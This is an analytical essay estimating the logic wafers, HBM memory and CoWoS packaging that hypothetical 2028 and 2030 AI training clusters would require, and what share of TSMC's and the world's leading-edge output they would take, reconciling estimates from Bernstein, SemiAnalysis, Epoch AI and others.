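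By that method, the 4 million accelerator dies in the 2028 Rubin-by-compute case would need about 120,000 wafers at 34 good dies per wafer, compared with 310,000 using SemiAnalysis's figures.

Rubin needs fewer wafers than the H100 for the same computing speed at 8-bit precision, but more at 16-bit. A Rubin has as many large dies as a Blackwell and 60 percent more transistors, but most of its gain in speed is at low precision. One N5 wafer provides 35 H100s. The Rubins from one N3 wafer are equivalent to about 56 H100s at 8 bits but only 25 at 16 bits.

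| Case | N3 wafers in 2028 | N5 wafers in 2028 | N3 wafers in 2030 | N5 wafers in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | — | 286,000 | — | 2.86 million |
| Rubin-by-compute | 310,000 (170,000–390,000) | 34,000 | 3.1 million (1.7–3.9 million) | 340,000 |
| Rubin-by-power | 550,000 (410,000–630,000) | 60,000 | 5.5 million (4.1–6.3 million) | 600,000 |

The ranges in parentheses reflect uncertainty in the number of packages but not in yields, which could be just as important. They assume 6.4 Rubins per N3 wafer throughout. All the figures are totals for one cluster, and TSMC could spread production of the wafers over more than one year.

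### Bernstein's estimate for the Terafab

An estimate for a much larger project, the Terafab, gives fewer wafers per gigawatt. Elon Musk announced the Terafab in March 2026 as a plan to make and package logic and memory chips at one site for Tesla, SpaceX and xAI. His stated goal is a terawatt of computing a year, which apparently means each year's chips would draw a terawatt when running. That is ten times the power of the 2030 cluster.

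The research firm Bernstein calculated that this would take 25.1 million logic wafers a year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's Terafab semiconductor project could cost $5 trillion, Bernstein claims*. A terawatt is 1,000 gigawatts, so that is about 25,000 wafers per gigawatt. Patel's figure is 61,000 per gigawatt for N3 and N5 combined.

Bernstein used the power of a rack to work out how many racks a terawatt would run, then converted the chips in those racks into wafers using die sizes and yields. It assumed about 825 square millimeters for an accelerator die and 800 for a CPU die. The rack power it assumed ranged from 120 kilowatts for Rubin to 600 kilowatts for Rubin Ultra, the next version. The lower figure is more typical of a Blackwell rack, which Chu and colleagues put at 120 to 140 kilowatts.

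The total of 25.1 million wafers fits the Rubin Ultra figure much better. HotHardware's *NVIDIA Lays Out Two-Year AI Roadmap With Beast Rubin GPU, Vera CPU* gives the same 600 kilowatts for a Rubin Ultra rack called NVL576, where 576 is the number of accelerator dies. A terawatt would run about 1.7 million of these racks, with 960 million accelerator dies, or 38 per wafer. Including the CPUs, each wafer would need to yield forty-some good dies, around 70 percent of the 62 that fit. With 120-kilowatt racks of 72 two-die packages, nearly every die on the wafer would have to work.

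Bernstein's total is lower because its figures imply more good dies from each wafer, not less silicon in each gigawatt. Counting only accelerators and CPUs, Bernstein's figures imply more than 40 good large dies per N3 wafer, while Patel's imply about 16. Bernstein's Rubin Ultra racks would have about 960,000 accelerator dies per gigawatt, compared with 700,000 for Rubin.

Bernstein's listed assumptions don't include switches, but adding them would close little of the gap. At 43 good dies per wafer, the accelerators, CPUs and switches in a gigawatt of Rubin racks would take about 24,000 wafers, only 4,000 of them for switches. The other 31,000 N3 wafers in Patel's estimate must come from lower yields or from chips that neither calculation lists.

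fernandovd, in *Terafab*, reached nearly the same total as Bernstein using Blackwell. The author, who worked for years at ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced chip-printing machines, assumed that 69 dies fit on a wafer and that 70 percent of them work. That gives roughly 25 Blackwell packages per wafer. A terawatt would run 600 million packages, which would take 24 million wafers, or 25 to 30 million with CPUs and networking included. The agreement with Bernstein is weaker evidence than it looks, since both calculations depend on an assumed yield of about 70 percent.

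Tom's Hardware mainly criticizes Bernstein's assumptions about fabs. It argues that a typical leading-edge logic fab starts about 20,000 wafers a month, not the 50,000 Bernstein assumed. That would change the number of fabs and their cost, but not the number of wafers. Tom's Hardware also raises its own fab count from 105 to 126 to allow for an 80 percent yield. If Bernstein's wafer total already includes yield losses, this adjustment would count them twice.

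At Bernstein's rate, a 10-gigawatt cluster would need about 250,000 logic wafers and a 100-gigawatt cluster 2.5 million, less than half of the totals in the Rubin-by-power case. SemiAnalysis's figures are the better guide to Rubin as TSMC makes it now, because the firm tracks orders and production in detail, while Bernstein called its calculation very rough. It is less clear which figures are better for 2030. TSMC would have several more years to improve its N3 yields, which could bring the wafer count down toward Bernstein's, but accelerators on a newer process might start out with more defects.

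## How much memory and packaging each cluster needs

Situational Awareness doesn't estimate how much high-bandwidth memory (HBM) or packaging the clusters need, but both can be calculated from the number of accelerators. The 2028 cluster would use roughly 13 to 23 percent of world HBM demand in 2026, and the 2030 cluster would use 1.3 to 2.3 times that demand. Packaging needs are mostly smaller relative to supply, and packaging capacity is easier to expand.

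### Memory in each cluster

An H100 carries 80 gigabytes of HBM and a Rubin carries 288. The memory industry usually counts in gigabits, with eight gigabits to a gigabyte. For the Rubin-by-compute case in 2028, the conversion is:

2 million packages × 288 gigabytes = 576 million gigabytes, or 0.58 exabytes

576 million gigabytes × 8 = 4.6 billion gigabits

World demand for HBM in 2026 is about 35 billion gigabits. This figure is inferred from Chiam and colleagues, who modeled how much ordinary memory (DRAM) would free up if people bought fewer phones and PCs. A 25 percent drop in shipments would free 27.69 billion gigabits, which they say is nearly 80 percent of the year's HBM demand. Dividing by 0.8 gives 34.6 billion gigabits, or 4.3 exabytes, enough for 15 million Rubins.

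| Case | HBM in 2028 | Share of 2026 demand | HBM in 2030 | Years of 2026 demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 0.8 exabytes (6.4 billion gigabits) | 18% | 8 exabytes (64 billion gigabits) | 1.8 |
| Rubin-by-compute | 0.58 exabytes (4.6 billion gigabits) | 13% | 5.8 exabytes (46 billion gigabits) | 1.3 |
| Rubin-by-power | 1.0 exabytes (8.1 billion gigabits) | 23% | 10 exabytes (81 billion gigabits) | 2.3 |

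The H100 case needs more memory than the Rubin-by-compute case because an H100 has more memory relative to its speed. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, while a Rubin has about 58 gigabytes per H100-equivalent if each package is worth five H100s. That conversion is uncertain, so the memory estimate is too. With 1.1 million to 2.5 million Rubins, the 2028 cluster would take 7 to 16 percent of the 2026 total.

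HBM is scarce, so output in 2026 may fall short of demand, and the cluster would then take a larger share of output than of demand. But output will grow before either cluster exists. For the 2030 cluster to take no more than a fifth of one year's HBM in the Rubin cases, output would have to reach 230 billion to 400 billion gigabits, or 7 to 12 times the demand in 2026. That would take growth of about 60 to 85 percent a year for four years.

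The HBM market did grow that fast in 2025. Epoch AI's *Methodology* cites Micron figures of about $18 billion for 2024 and $35 billion for 2025. These figures are in dollars, and prices differ between generations of HBM, so the number of gigabits may have grown at a different rate. The pace would also be harder to sustain as the market grows, since 400 billion gigabits is about equal to world demand for all types of DRAM in 2026.

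Better accelerators probably won't reduce the amount of memory a cluster needs. Newer chips do more arithmetic, so the cluster needs fewer packages, but each package tends to hold more HBM. Rubin Ultra joins four dies in a package instead of two, and Chiam and colleagues expect it to have about four times Rubin's memory. If each die is about as fast as one of Rubin's, a cluster of Rubin Ultras would need twice as much HBM as a Rubin cluster with the same computing power.

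The increase in HBM per gigawatt is even larger. A 600-kilowatt Rubin Ultra rack has 576 dies in 144 packages, so one gigawatt of racks would have 240,000 packages and about 276 petabytes of HBM (a petabyte is a million gigabytes), compared with 101 petabytes for a gigawatt of Rubins. A 100-gigawatt cluster of Rubin Ultras would need about 28 exabytes, or more than six years of HBM at the 2026 rate.

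### Who buys HBM now

The American chip designers Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon bought almost all of the world's HBM in late 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) tracks how many components went into their accelerators. Their combined share of HBM supply rose from about two-thirds in 2024 to 92 percent in the third quarter of 2025 and 97 percent in the fourth.

Epoch AI calculates these shares by estimating how many chips each company made, multiplying by the amount of memory in each chip and the price of that memory, and dividing by the size of the HBM market, so they are shares of spending, not of gigabits. The fourth-quarter figure is sensitive to assumptions about unfinished chips in Nvidia's inventory. The estimate for all of 2025, about 90 percent, is more reliable.

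Part of the increase came from a collapse in Chinese purchases after American export controls took effect at the end of 2024, just as the American designers moved to chips with more memory. Chinese companies had stockpiled HBM before the controls, and Samsung alone shipped them an estimated 7 million stacks in December 2024.

Few HBM buyers outside AI are left to outbid, so a developer building a giant cluster would have to take most of its HBM from other AI companies or wait for manufacturers to make more. Epoch AI expects the shortage to last through 2027 and says customers have reportedly offered to pay for new SK Hynix production lines, including the chip-printing machines.

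Thirteen to 23 percent of the supply is a lot for one cluster, but one developer may already be getting about that much. Nvidia took 69 percent of the world's HBM in 2025, up from 46 percent the year before. In March 2026, Patel guessed that OpenAI would have access to a quarter of the Blackwell chips deployed that year. If Nvidia's share of HBM has stayed the same and most of it goes into Blackwells, OpenAI gets about 17 percent. OpenAI spreads those chips over many sites and most kinds of cloud provider, so they are less concentrated than they would be in a single training cluster. The 2028 cluster wouldn't need a larger share of HBM than the largest AI developers have now, but the 2030 cluster would unless production grows severalfold.

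### Turning ordinary memory into HBM

Memory makers can produce more HBM by using wafers that would otherwise become ordinary DRAM for phones, PCs and servers. But according to Chiam and colleagues, a gigabit of HBM uses about three times as much wafer as a gigabit of ordinary DRAM, and the ratio is rising to nearly four with HBM4, the generation in Rubin. They expect it to rise further with HBM4E, the next generation.

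Several things push the ratio up. Vertical connections through the stack and circuits for a much wider interface take up area on each HBM die. Stacking also compounds the losses. If each layer of a 12-die stack has a 98 percent chance of being good and bonding properly, only 78 percent of stacks (0.98^12) will work. Speed requirements raise the ratio further. Nvidia wants each HBM4 data connection to carry about 11 gigabits a second, and manufacturers have struggled to make enough memory that fast.

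HBM accounts for about 9 percent of world DRAM demand in 2026, measured in gigabits. But it takes 22 to 28 percent of DRAM wafers, because it needs three to four times as much wafer area per gigabit as other DRAM.

The same exchange rate limits how much HBM the world could get by making fewer consumer devices. The 27.69 billion gigabits freed by a 25 percent drop in shipments would become only 7 billion to 9 billion gigabits of HBM, roughly enough for the 2028 cluster in the Rubin-by-power case. Chiam and colleagues expect a drop of only 10 to 15 percent. If their figures scale proportionally, making no phones or PCs at all would free about 111 billion gigabits, enough for 28 billion to 37 billion gigabits of HBM. That is still less than the 2030 cluster needs, which is 46 billion in the Rubin-by-compute case and 81 billion in the Rubin-by-power case.

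Memory makers also have less reason than before to switch production to HBM. HBM was once much more profitable than ordinary DRAM, but DRAM prices have risen so far that DRAM's profit margins now match or beat those on HBM contracts. Chiam and colleagues think AI companies will have to pay more to get memory makers to move additional wafers to HBM, probably from 2027, when the next round of contracts begins.

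An obvious alternative is to build accelerators with ordinary DRAM and get three or four times as much memory from each wafer. Patel thinks this would waste the chip. A logic die has a limited length of edge, and all of its data has to enter and leave there. One HBM4 stack takes up 11 to 13 millimeters of edge and moves data over 2,048 connections at about 10 billion transfers a second:

2,048 bits × 10 billion transfers a second ÷ 8 = about 2.5 terabytes a second

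Ordinary DDR5 memory in the same space would have 64 or 128 connections, each making about 8 billion transfers a second, for a total of 64 to 128 gigabytes a second. The accelerator would receive data 20 to 40 times more slowly, and most of its arithmetic circuits would sit idle. A developer could accept slower models to save memory, but Patel says customers have shown little interest in slower models, since people pay most for work they want done soon.

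### DRAM wafers

Patel estimates a gigawatt of Rubin takes about 170,000 DRAM wafers, nearly three times the number of logic wafers. One DRAM wafer supplies about two Rubins. At that rate, the Rubin-by-power case needs 1.7 million DRAM wafers in 2028 and 17 million in 2030. The Rubin-by-compute case needs about 970,000 and 9.7 million in the same years.

Patel doesn't say whether this includes the ordinary memory attached to the system's CPUs. Each Vera CPU has 1,536 gigabytes, three times as much as its predecessor, according to Chiam and colleagues. A Rubin rack has 36 of these CPUs, so it holds 55 terabytes of ordinary DRAM, compared with 21 terabytes of HBM. Across 3.5 million Rubins, the CPU memory adds up to 2.7 exabytes, or 21.5 billion gigabits.

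The cluster's share of world DRAM production can be worked out without knowing the number of wafers. Counting each gigabit of HBM as several gigabits of ordinary DRAM puts both kinds of memory on the same scale:

share of DRAM wafers = (r × cluster's HBM + cluster's CPU memory) ÷ (r × world HBM + other world DRAM)

Here r is the extra wafer area that HBM uses, between 3 and 4. Chiam and colleagues' figures imply total DRAM demand of about 396 billion gigabits in 2026, which leaves 361 billion after subtracting HBM. With r at 4, the Rubin-by-power cluster in 2028 gives:

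(4 × 8.1 + 21.5) ÷ (4 × 35 + 361) = 54 ÷ 501 = 11 percent

With r at 3, the result is 10 percent, of which HBM accounts for 5 to 6 percentage points. The 2030 cluster is ten times larger, so its HBM would take 52 to 64 percent of the wafers the world needs for DRAM in 2026. Its HBM and CPU memory together would take about all of them.

This also gives a rough estimate of how many DRAM wafers the world makes. If Patel's 170,000 includes CPU memory, then 17 million wafers is about one year of world output, or 1.4 million a month. If it covers only HBM, world output is 27 million to 33 million a year, or 2.2 million to 2.7 million a month. Bernstein, the research firm that analyzed Musk's Terafab, puts world capacity for memory and the most advanced logic combined at about 5 million wafers a month, according to Wallstreetcn's *Bernstein "Pours Cold Water"* (2026). Both DRAM estimates are below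 that total, which presumably includes flash storage as well.

### A monthly figure printed as an annual one

Bernstein's study of the Terafab seems to contradict Patel's memory estimate. According to Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing Elon Musk's TeraFab*, making a terawatt of chips a year would take 15.824 million HBM wafers, or about 16,000 per gigawatt. That is less than a tenth of Patel's 170,000. At Bernstein's rate, the 100-gigawatt cluster would need 1.6 million memory wafers instead of 17 million.

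The 15.8 million memory wafers that Tom's Hardware gives as an annual figure is almost certainly a monthly one. Bernstein's upper estimate is 358 fabs, each starting 50,000 wafers a month, or 17.9 million a month in total. The same estimate includes 25.1 million logic wafers a year, or 2.1 million a month, which leaves 15.8 million memory wafers a month. Wallstreetcn likewise reports 7 million to 18 million wafer starts a month, mostly for HBM.

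If Bernstein's estimate is a monthly figure, it comes to 190 million memory wafers a year for a terawatt, or 190,000 per gigawatt, which is close to Patel's estimate. The monthly reading also raises the number of fabs needed for the Terafab. Tom's Hardware calculated that about nine large DRAM fabs would be enough if no wafers were wasted, but with the monthly figure it would take about 105 fabs, each making 150,000 wafers a month.

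The agreement with Patel is partly a coincidence, because his estimate is for Rubin and Bernstein's upper estimate is for Rubin Ultra, which has about 2.7 times as much HBM per gigawatt. To supply that much HBM with only 12 percent more wafers, Bernstein must assume more usable memory from each wafer, just as it assumed more working logic dies. Its figures imply about 1,460 gigabytes of HBM per wafer. Patel's imply about 590 gigabytes if his count covers HBM alone, or 990 to 1,120 if it includes CPU memory.

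The lower end of Bernstein's range is 142 fabs, or 85,000 wafers per gigawatt including logic, which is well below Patel's figure. That estimate may be for a system with less memory than Rubin Ultra, but the published summaries don't break the number down. Patel's figure is better for a cluster of Rubins because he gave it specifically for that chip.

### Packages per wafer

TSMC's CoWoS packaging also uses wafers, in this case to carry the interposers. The number of packages per wafer depends on the area each package needs.

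Nvidia's total packaging use gives a rough estimate of how many H100 packages come from each CoWoS wafer. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia used 187,000 CoWoS wafers in 2024, and JP Morgan estimates 192,000. Aschenbrenner expected Nvidia to ship about 5 million data center chips that year. Dividing 5 million by 187,000 gives about 27 packages per wafer. Some of those chips were newer and larger than the H100, so the H100 figure could be slightly higher.

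Epoch AI allows 11 by 11 millimeters for each HBM stack. A logic die of 26 by 33 millimeters with three stacks on each side would measure 48 by 33 millimeters, and 32 rectangles of that size fit on a 300-millimeter wafer. Gaps between the parts and some failures would reduce that number, so 27 per wafer is reasonable.

Rubin needs about twice the area. Notebookcheck describes its package as four times the largest area that a chip-printing machine can expose at once, up from 3.3 times for Blackwell. Four exposures of 26 by 33 millimeters cover 3,432 square millimeters. A wafer fits 14 packages of that area if each is a rectangle of 52 by 66 millimeters, or 12 if each is square. The estimates here use 13. *TSMC CoWoS yields top 98% as capacity expands* (Chen, 2026) reports that more than 98 percent of packages work, so yield hardly changes the result.

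CoWoS capacity has grown so quickly that the comparison depends heavily on the year chosen. Epoch AI's sources put it at 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 and 65,000 to 75,000 at the end of 2025. TrendForce (2026) cited an estimate of 120,000 to 140,000 a month for TSMC in 2026. The table uses 130,000 a month, or 1.56 million a year.

| Case | CoWoS wafers in 2028 | Months of 2026 capacity | CoWoS wafers in 2030 | Years of 2026 capacity |
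|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 370,000 | 2.8 | 3.7 million | 2.4 |
| Rubin-by-compute | 150,000 | 1.2 | 1.5 million | 1.0 |
| Rubin-by-power | 270,000 | 2.1 | 2.7 million | 1.7 |

Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia used 377,000 CoWoS wafers for everything it made in 2025. The 2028 cluster would need about as many wafers in the H100 case and 70 percent as many in the Rubin-by-power case.

Unlike with logic, newer chips clearly need less packaging for the same computing power. If one Rubin equals five H100s, a CoWoS wafer of Rubins provides 65 H100-equivalents, compared with 27 for a wafer of H100s. Rubin's two dies take up more of the package relative to the memory around them, and each does more arithmetic.

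### Expanding packaging and memory

TSMC's expansion since 2024 largely supports Aschenbrenner's view that CoWoS is "easy" to expand. Capacity grew eight- to tenfold in the three years to the end of 2026. Eastmoney's *消息称台积电CoWoS 2027年月产能目标至少20万片* (2026), republished from the Taiwanese trade paper DIGITIMES, says that TSMC originally aimed for 110,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026 and is now set to pass 130,000. The target for 2027 is reportedly at least 200,000 a month (Chen, 2026, *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027*), and Eastmoney adds that the market expects 240,000 to 260,000 by the end of that year. These numbers come from equipment suppliers and market talk because TSMC doesn't publish its packaging capacity.

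At 200,000 wafers a month, the 2030 cluster would take about eight months of output in the Rubin-by-compute case and 13 months in the Rubin-by-power case. The whole industry may already be close to that rate. TrendForce's estimate adds 50,000 to 60,000 wafers a month from outside packaging companies. Chiam and colleagues name ASE and Amkor among them. Google and Amazon are also adopting Intel's competing method, EMIB, for some of their chips.

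Packaging has nevertheless stayed scarce. Epoch AI found that the same four designers used 98 to 99 percent of CoWoS capacity in late 2024 and early 2025, then about 80 to 85 percent as TSMC expanded. In March 2026 Chiam and colleagues described CoWoS as "tight but easing", but by July TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, was calling it extremely tight (Wang, 2026, *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*). In September, *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) still found a shortage.

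Some of this scarcity is deliberate, because TSMC plans its packaging around the number of N3 logic wafers it can make. Chiam and colleagues explain that packaging lines would be useless without dies. A CoWoS wafer holds about 13 Rubins and an N3 wafer supplies enough dies for 6.4, so TSMC needs roughly one packaging wafer for every two N3 wafers. More N3 wafers would give it a reason to build more packaging.

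Memory has been harder to expand. Patel says memory makers lost money in 2023 and stopped building fabs, then waited for prices to rise before starting again. A new fab takes about two years to build, so he doesn't expect much new space until late 2027 or 2028. Meanwhile, manufacturers are fitting more machines into existing buildings, and Micron has bought an older fab in Taiwan. Packaging equipment arrives about seven to nine months after TSMC orders it.

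## What share of leading-edge output one cluster would take

At 2026 production rates, the 2028 cluster would take between 5 and 29 percent of a year's leading-edge wafers, and the 2030 cluster would take between half a year's supply and nearly three years' supply. Part of that spread comes from the choice of chip, but more comes from which processes count as leading-edge and whether the total covers only TSMC or the whole world.

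### Aschenbrenner's count for 2024

In the H100 case, the 2028 cluster would take 6 percent of the 4.8 million leading-edge wafers a year that Aschenbrenner counts at TSMC, and the 2030 cluster would take 60 percent. Without the 7-nanometer family, the total falls to 3.0 million and the shares rise to 9.5 percent and 95 percent.

Situational Awareness claims that "~100% of TSMC's output for a year" could already support the trillion-dollar cluster. This seems to use the narrower count, which leaves out the 7-nanometer lines. With those lines included, the cluster would need 60 percent. The chapter's 2024 figures have the same ambiguity. Its 150,000 to 300,000 wafers for AI chips are 5 to 10 percent of the total without the 7-nanometer lines, or 3 to 6 percent with them. The table gives 5 to 10 percent, while its footnote gives 3 to 10 percent, which covers both counts.

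The narrow count is more useful because today's leading accelerators use 5- or 3-nanometer dies. It still overstates the capacity available for actual H100s, which can use only the 5-nanometer lines, or 1.8 million wafers a year. If built from H100s, the 2028 cluster would take 16 percent of a year's 5-nanometer capacity, and the 2030 cluster would take 19 months of that capacity.

These figures are all for capacity, and TSMC's output in 2024 was lower. Epoch AI estimates output by dividing TSMC's revenue from each process by a price per wafer, about $17,500 for 5 nanometers (N5) and $20,000 for 3 nanometers (N3). Its quarterly figures for 2024 add up to 1.53 million N5 wafers and 710,000 N3 wafers, and the total is a quarter less than Aschenbrenner's 3.0 million. Most of the gap is in N3. He counted the 100,000 wafers a month that TSMC was building up to, while Epoch AI's estimate averages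 59,000 a month.

Output then grew by more than half in a year, to 3.45 million N3 and N5 wafers in 2025. The N3 count in that total is probably slightly high, because SemiAnalysis counted 7 percent fewer N3 wafers shipped that year.

| What the total counts | Wafers a year | H100 case in 2028 | H100 case in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7, 5 and 3 nm, Aschenbrenner's capacity | 4.8 million | 6% | 60% |
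| 5 and 3 nm, Aschenbrenner's capacity | 3.0 million | 9.5% | 95% |
| 5 nm only, Aschenbrenner's capacity | 1.8 million | 16% | 159% |
| 5 and 3 nm, TSMC's output in 2024 | 2.25 million | 13% | 127% |
| 5 and 3 nm, TSMC's output in 2025 | 3.45 million | 8% | 83% |

### N3 capacity in 2026

Rubin's dies are made on N3, so the closest comparison for the Rubin cases is with N3 capacity alone. Estimates of that capacity come from unnamed people in the supply chain and agree fairly well. TechNode's *TSMC 3nm capacity still tight, prices seen rising 15% in second half* (2026) gives 160,000 to 175,000 wafers a month for the second quarter. TrendForce's *TSMC 3nm Monthly Wafer Starts to Hit 180K by Early 4Q26* (2026) gives nearly 150,000 for the first half of the year, rising to 180,000 early in the fourth quarter. TechNode's *TSMC's 2nm monthly capacity to reach 100,000 wafers* (2026) also gives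 180,000, but it relies on the same Taiwanese newspaper, so it isn't independent evidence.

TSMC can make 160,000 to 175,000 N3 wafers a month, or 1.92 to 2.10 million a year. The 2028 cluster would take 15 to 16 percent of a year's output in the Rubin-by-compute case and 26 to 29 percent in the Rubin-by-power case. The 2030 cluster would take 1.5 to 1.6 years of N3 output in the first case and 2.6 to 2.9 years in the second. Uncertainty in the number of packages widens the 2028 range to between 8 and 33 percent.

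TSMC adds this capacity in phases, each of which makes 25,000 N3 wafers a month, or 300,000 a year, according to Global Semi Research's *Decoding TSMC's Advanced Process Roadmap* (2026), which summarizes an interview with an industry expert. The main N3 site, Fab 18B in southern Taiwan, will have eight phases. The 2028 cluster would need about one phase's output for a year in the Rubin-by-compute case and nearly two in the Rubin-by-power case. The 2030 cluster would need a year's output from 10 phases in the compute case and 18 in the power case.

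The Rubin systems in the 2028 cluster would also use N5 wafers, but at most 60,000 of them, less than 3 percent of what TSMC made in 2025.

### Adding N2, Samsung and Intel

TSMC began ramping up its 2-nanometer process, N2, as AI demand exceeded N3 capacity. TrendForce puts N2 capacity at 50,000 to 60,000 wafers a month in the first half of 2026, over 80,000 early in the fourth quarter and close to 100,000 at the end of the year. TMTPost's later report *台积电2nm芯片月产能到年底或达12万片* raised the year-end figure to 120,000, because Apple, Nvidia and other large customers had increased their orders by 10 to 20 percent. The average is probably around 70,000 wafers a month, or a little over 800,000 for the year.

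Rubin doesn't use N2, but later accelerators will. Chiam and colleagues report that the main computing dies in AMD's MI400 already use it. An estimate of a 2030 cluster's share should therefore include N2 in total leading-edge output.

TSMC's 2026 total comes to about 5.0 million wafers, made up of about 2.0 million N3, 800,000 N2 and 2.2 million N5. This could be slightly too high, because the N5 figure is from 2025 and TSMC is converting some N5 lines to N3, so some capacity may be counted twice.

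Samsung and Intel make the rest of the world's leading-edge logic, and their output is harder to count. Epoch AI assumes that TSMC has 85 to 95 percent of world capacity at 5 nanometers and below, with 90 percent as the middle value. Dividing 5.0 million by those shares gives a world total of 5.3 to 5.9 million wafers, or about 5.5 million.

Shilov (2026), in *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap*, puts the capacity of Intel's Fab 52 in Arizona at about 40,000 wafers a month, the clearest figure for either competitor. At full output that would be 480,000 a year, nearly a tenth of the world total. But Intel's revenue suggests that it makes far fewer advanced wafers than TSMC. Shilov estimates that less than 20 percent of Intel Foundry's $17.8 billion revenue in 2025, or under $3.6 billion, came from its most advanced processes. TSMC earned about $62 billion from N3 and N5. Intel Foundry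 earned only $307 million from companies other than Intel, mostly for packaging.

No comparable wafer count exists for Samsung. Chiam and colleagues report that Samsung has won work on two Tesla AI chips, which TSMC will also make, and has entered Nvidia's data center supply chain.

Epoch AI's range implies that Samsung and Intel together made between 180,000 and 610,000 leading-edge wafers in 2025. The 2028 Rubin clusters would need about the same number, 340,000 to 610,000 including N5 wafers. But Nvidia would have to redesign Rubin before another company could make it.

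| Case | 2028, share of 2026 N3 capacity | 2028, share of 2026 world output | 2030, years of N3 capacity | 2030, years of world output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | — | 5% | — | 0.5 |
| Rubin-by-compute | 15–16% | 6% | 1.5–1.6 | 0.6 |
| Rubin-by-power | 26–29% | 11% | 2.6–2.9 | 1.1 |

The world columns use a total of 5.5 million wafers, N3 and N5 combined, and show how much of the world's most advanced silicon would go into one cluster. The N3 columns are a better guide to whether Nvidia could get the wafers, because Nvidia can't substitute N5 wafers for N3 ones.

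### AI's share so far

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the four American designers that buy most of the world's HBM used only about 11 percent of the world's leading-edge logic wafers in both 2024 and 2025. But the methodology behind that estimate gives 7.1 percent for 2024 and 10 percent for 2025, and a separate Epoch AI analysis gives about 12 percent for 2025.

The 10 and 12 percent figures for 2025 differ mostly because they use different world totals. Ten percent of the year's 3.8 million wafers is about 380,000. Twelve percent of the smaller total, 3.2 to 3.5 million, is about 380,000 to 420,000. The smaller total covers roughly September 2024 to August 2025, when TSMC would have made the wafers for chips shipped in 2025.

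For 2024, the lower figure fits better with the rest of Epoch AI's data. Epoch estimates that the four designers spent $3.1 billion on logic wafers. At $17,500 each, that buys 177,000 wafers, or 7.1 percent of a world total of 2.5 million. An 11 percent share would have cost about $4.8 billion.

Aschenbrenner's estimate for 2024 holds up well. The 177,000 wafers are near the bottom of his range of 150,000 to 300,000 and amount to 6 percent of his narrow total. Epoch AI's count also leaves out Meta, Microsoft, Tesla and the Chinese designers, as well as network chips and general-purpose processors, according to its *FAQ*.

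For 2026, Aschenbrenner's table puts AI chips at about 25 percent of TSMC's 2024 capacity, which is 750,000 wafers on the narrow count or 1.2 million on the wide one. Chiam and colleagues estimate that AI takes just under 60 percent of N3 output in 2026, or roughly 1.1 to 1.2 million wafers. Those wafers alone would equal about 40 percent of TSMC's 2024 capacity on the narrow count and nearly 25 percent on the wide one. This doesn't include Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which use the 5-nanometer family. Chiam and colleagues expected Nvidia to ship more Blackwells than Rubins in 2026.

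But their 60 percent includes processors and network chips, while Aschenbrenner's column covers only accelerators. Shilov reports that TSMC expects its wafer shipments for accelerators to increase 11-fold between 2022 and 2026, an average of 82 percent a year. Applying that rate to Epoch AI's 2025 estimate gives a rough figure for accelerators alone of about 700,000 wafers in 2026, or 23 percent of the narrow total. Growth may well have been faster than average in 2026 because so many designs moved to N3 at once. Aschenbrenner's 25 percent looks about right for accelerators but much too low for all the advanced silicon in AI data centers.

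Aschenbrenner worried less about chips than about power, partly because AI used less than 10 percent of TSMC's leading-edge production in 2024 and could take over more of it. Chiam and colleagues project that AI will take 86 percent of N3 output in 2027, leaving little more N3 output for it to take over. AI could still take over some capacity on N2, where phone companies are moving their next designs.

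### A revenue share used as a wafer share

TSMC's reports can make AI's share look smaller than it is. A June 2025 audit of Aschenbrenner's forecasts concluded that AI logic would take roughly 6 to 7 percent of TSMC's leading-edge volume that year. It divided a Morgan Stanley forecast of 688,000 wafers for AI processors by 10 to 12 million leading-edge wafers, which is 70 to 80 percent of the 14 to 15 million wafers that TSMC planned to ship. That estimate of leading-edge volume is two to three times Aschenbrenner's 4.8 million.

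The 70 to 80 percent figure comes from a chart under the heading "Wafer Sales Plan" in TSMC's 2024 annual report, which also lists 58 percent for 2023 and 69 percent for 2024. On the previous page, TSMC gives the same percentages for those two years as the share of wafer *revenue* from processes at 7 nanometers and below, so the 2025 plan is almost certainly a share of revenue too. Advanced wafers cost much more than older ones, so they make up a far smaller share of wafers than of revenue.

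TSMC (2026) reported that in 2025 it shipped 15.0 million wafers and earned 74 percent of its wafer revenue from processes at 7 nanometers and below. N3 and N5 brought in 60 percent of wafer revenue, leaving 14 percent, or about $14.5 billion, for the 7-nanometer family. If those 7-nanometer wafers sold for around $10,000 each, TSMC shipped about 1.45 million of them. Adding Epoch AI's figure of 3.45 million N3 and N5 wafers gives 4.9 million, about a third of all the wafers TSMC shipped.

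With that denominator, Morgan Stanley's 688,000 wafers would be 14 percent of leading-edge output, twice what the audit found. Epoch AI's later estimate of about 380,000 wafers for the four designers would be 8 percent. The audit's figure is fairly close to Epoch AI's share, but only because a high forecast of AI wafers partly offset the inflated total for leading-edge output. Aschenbrenner's table has no row for 2025, but steady growth between his figures for 2024 and 2026 would put that year's share at about 14 percent.

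### How much of the capacity one buyer could get

A fab's nameplate capacity is the number of wafers it could start if every line ran as planned. In 2024, TSMC had an annual capacity of about 17 million wafers across all its processes but shipped 12.9 million, or 76 percent. Much of the idle equipment belonged to older processes that can't make AI chips, but the more advanced lines weren't always full either. Global Semi Research says Fab 15B, which makes 7-nanometer chips among others, ran at around 70 percent of capacity for a long time before filling up at the end of 2025.

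N3, by contrast, is short of capacity. Chiam and colleagues expected TSMC to run it at more than 100 percent of its nameplate capacity in the second half of 2026, partly by moving some manufacturing steps to other fabs. They didn't expect TSMC to meet demand within two years, because it needs more cleanroom space before it can install more machines. TechInsights' *Industry Performance (TCI Graphics)* (2026) described N3 as fully booked through 2026 and 2027. TechNode reported in June that TSMC planned to raise N3 prices by up to 15 percent.

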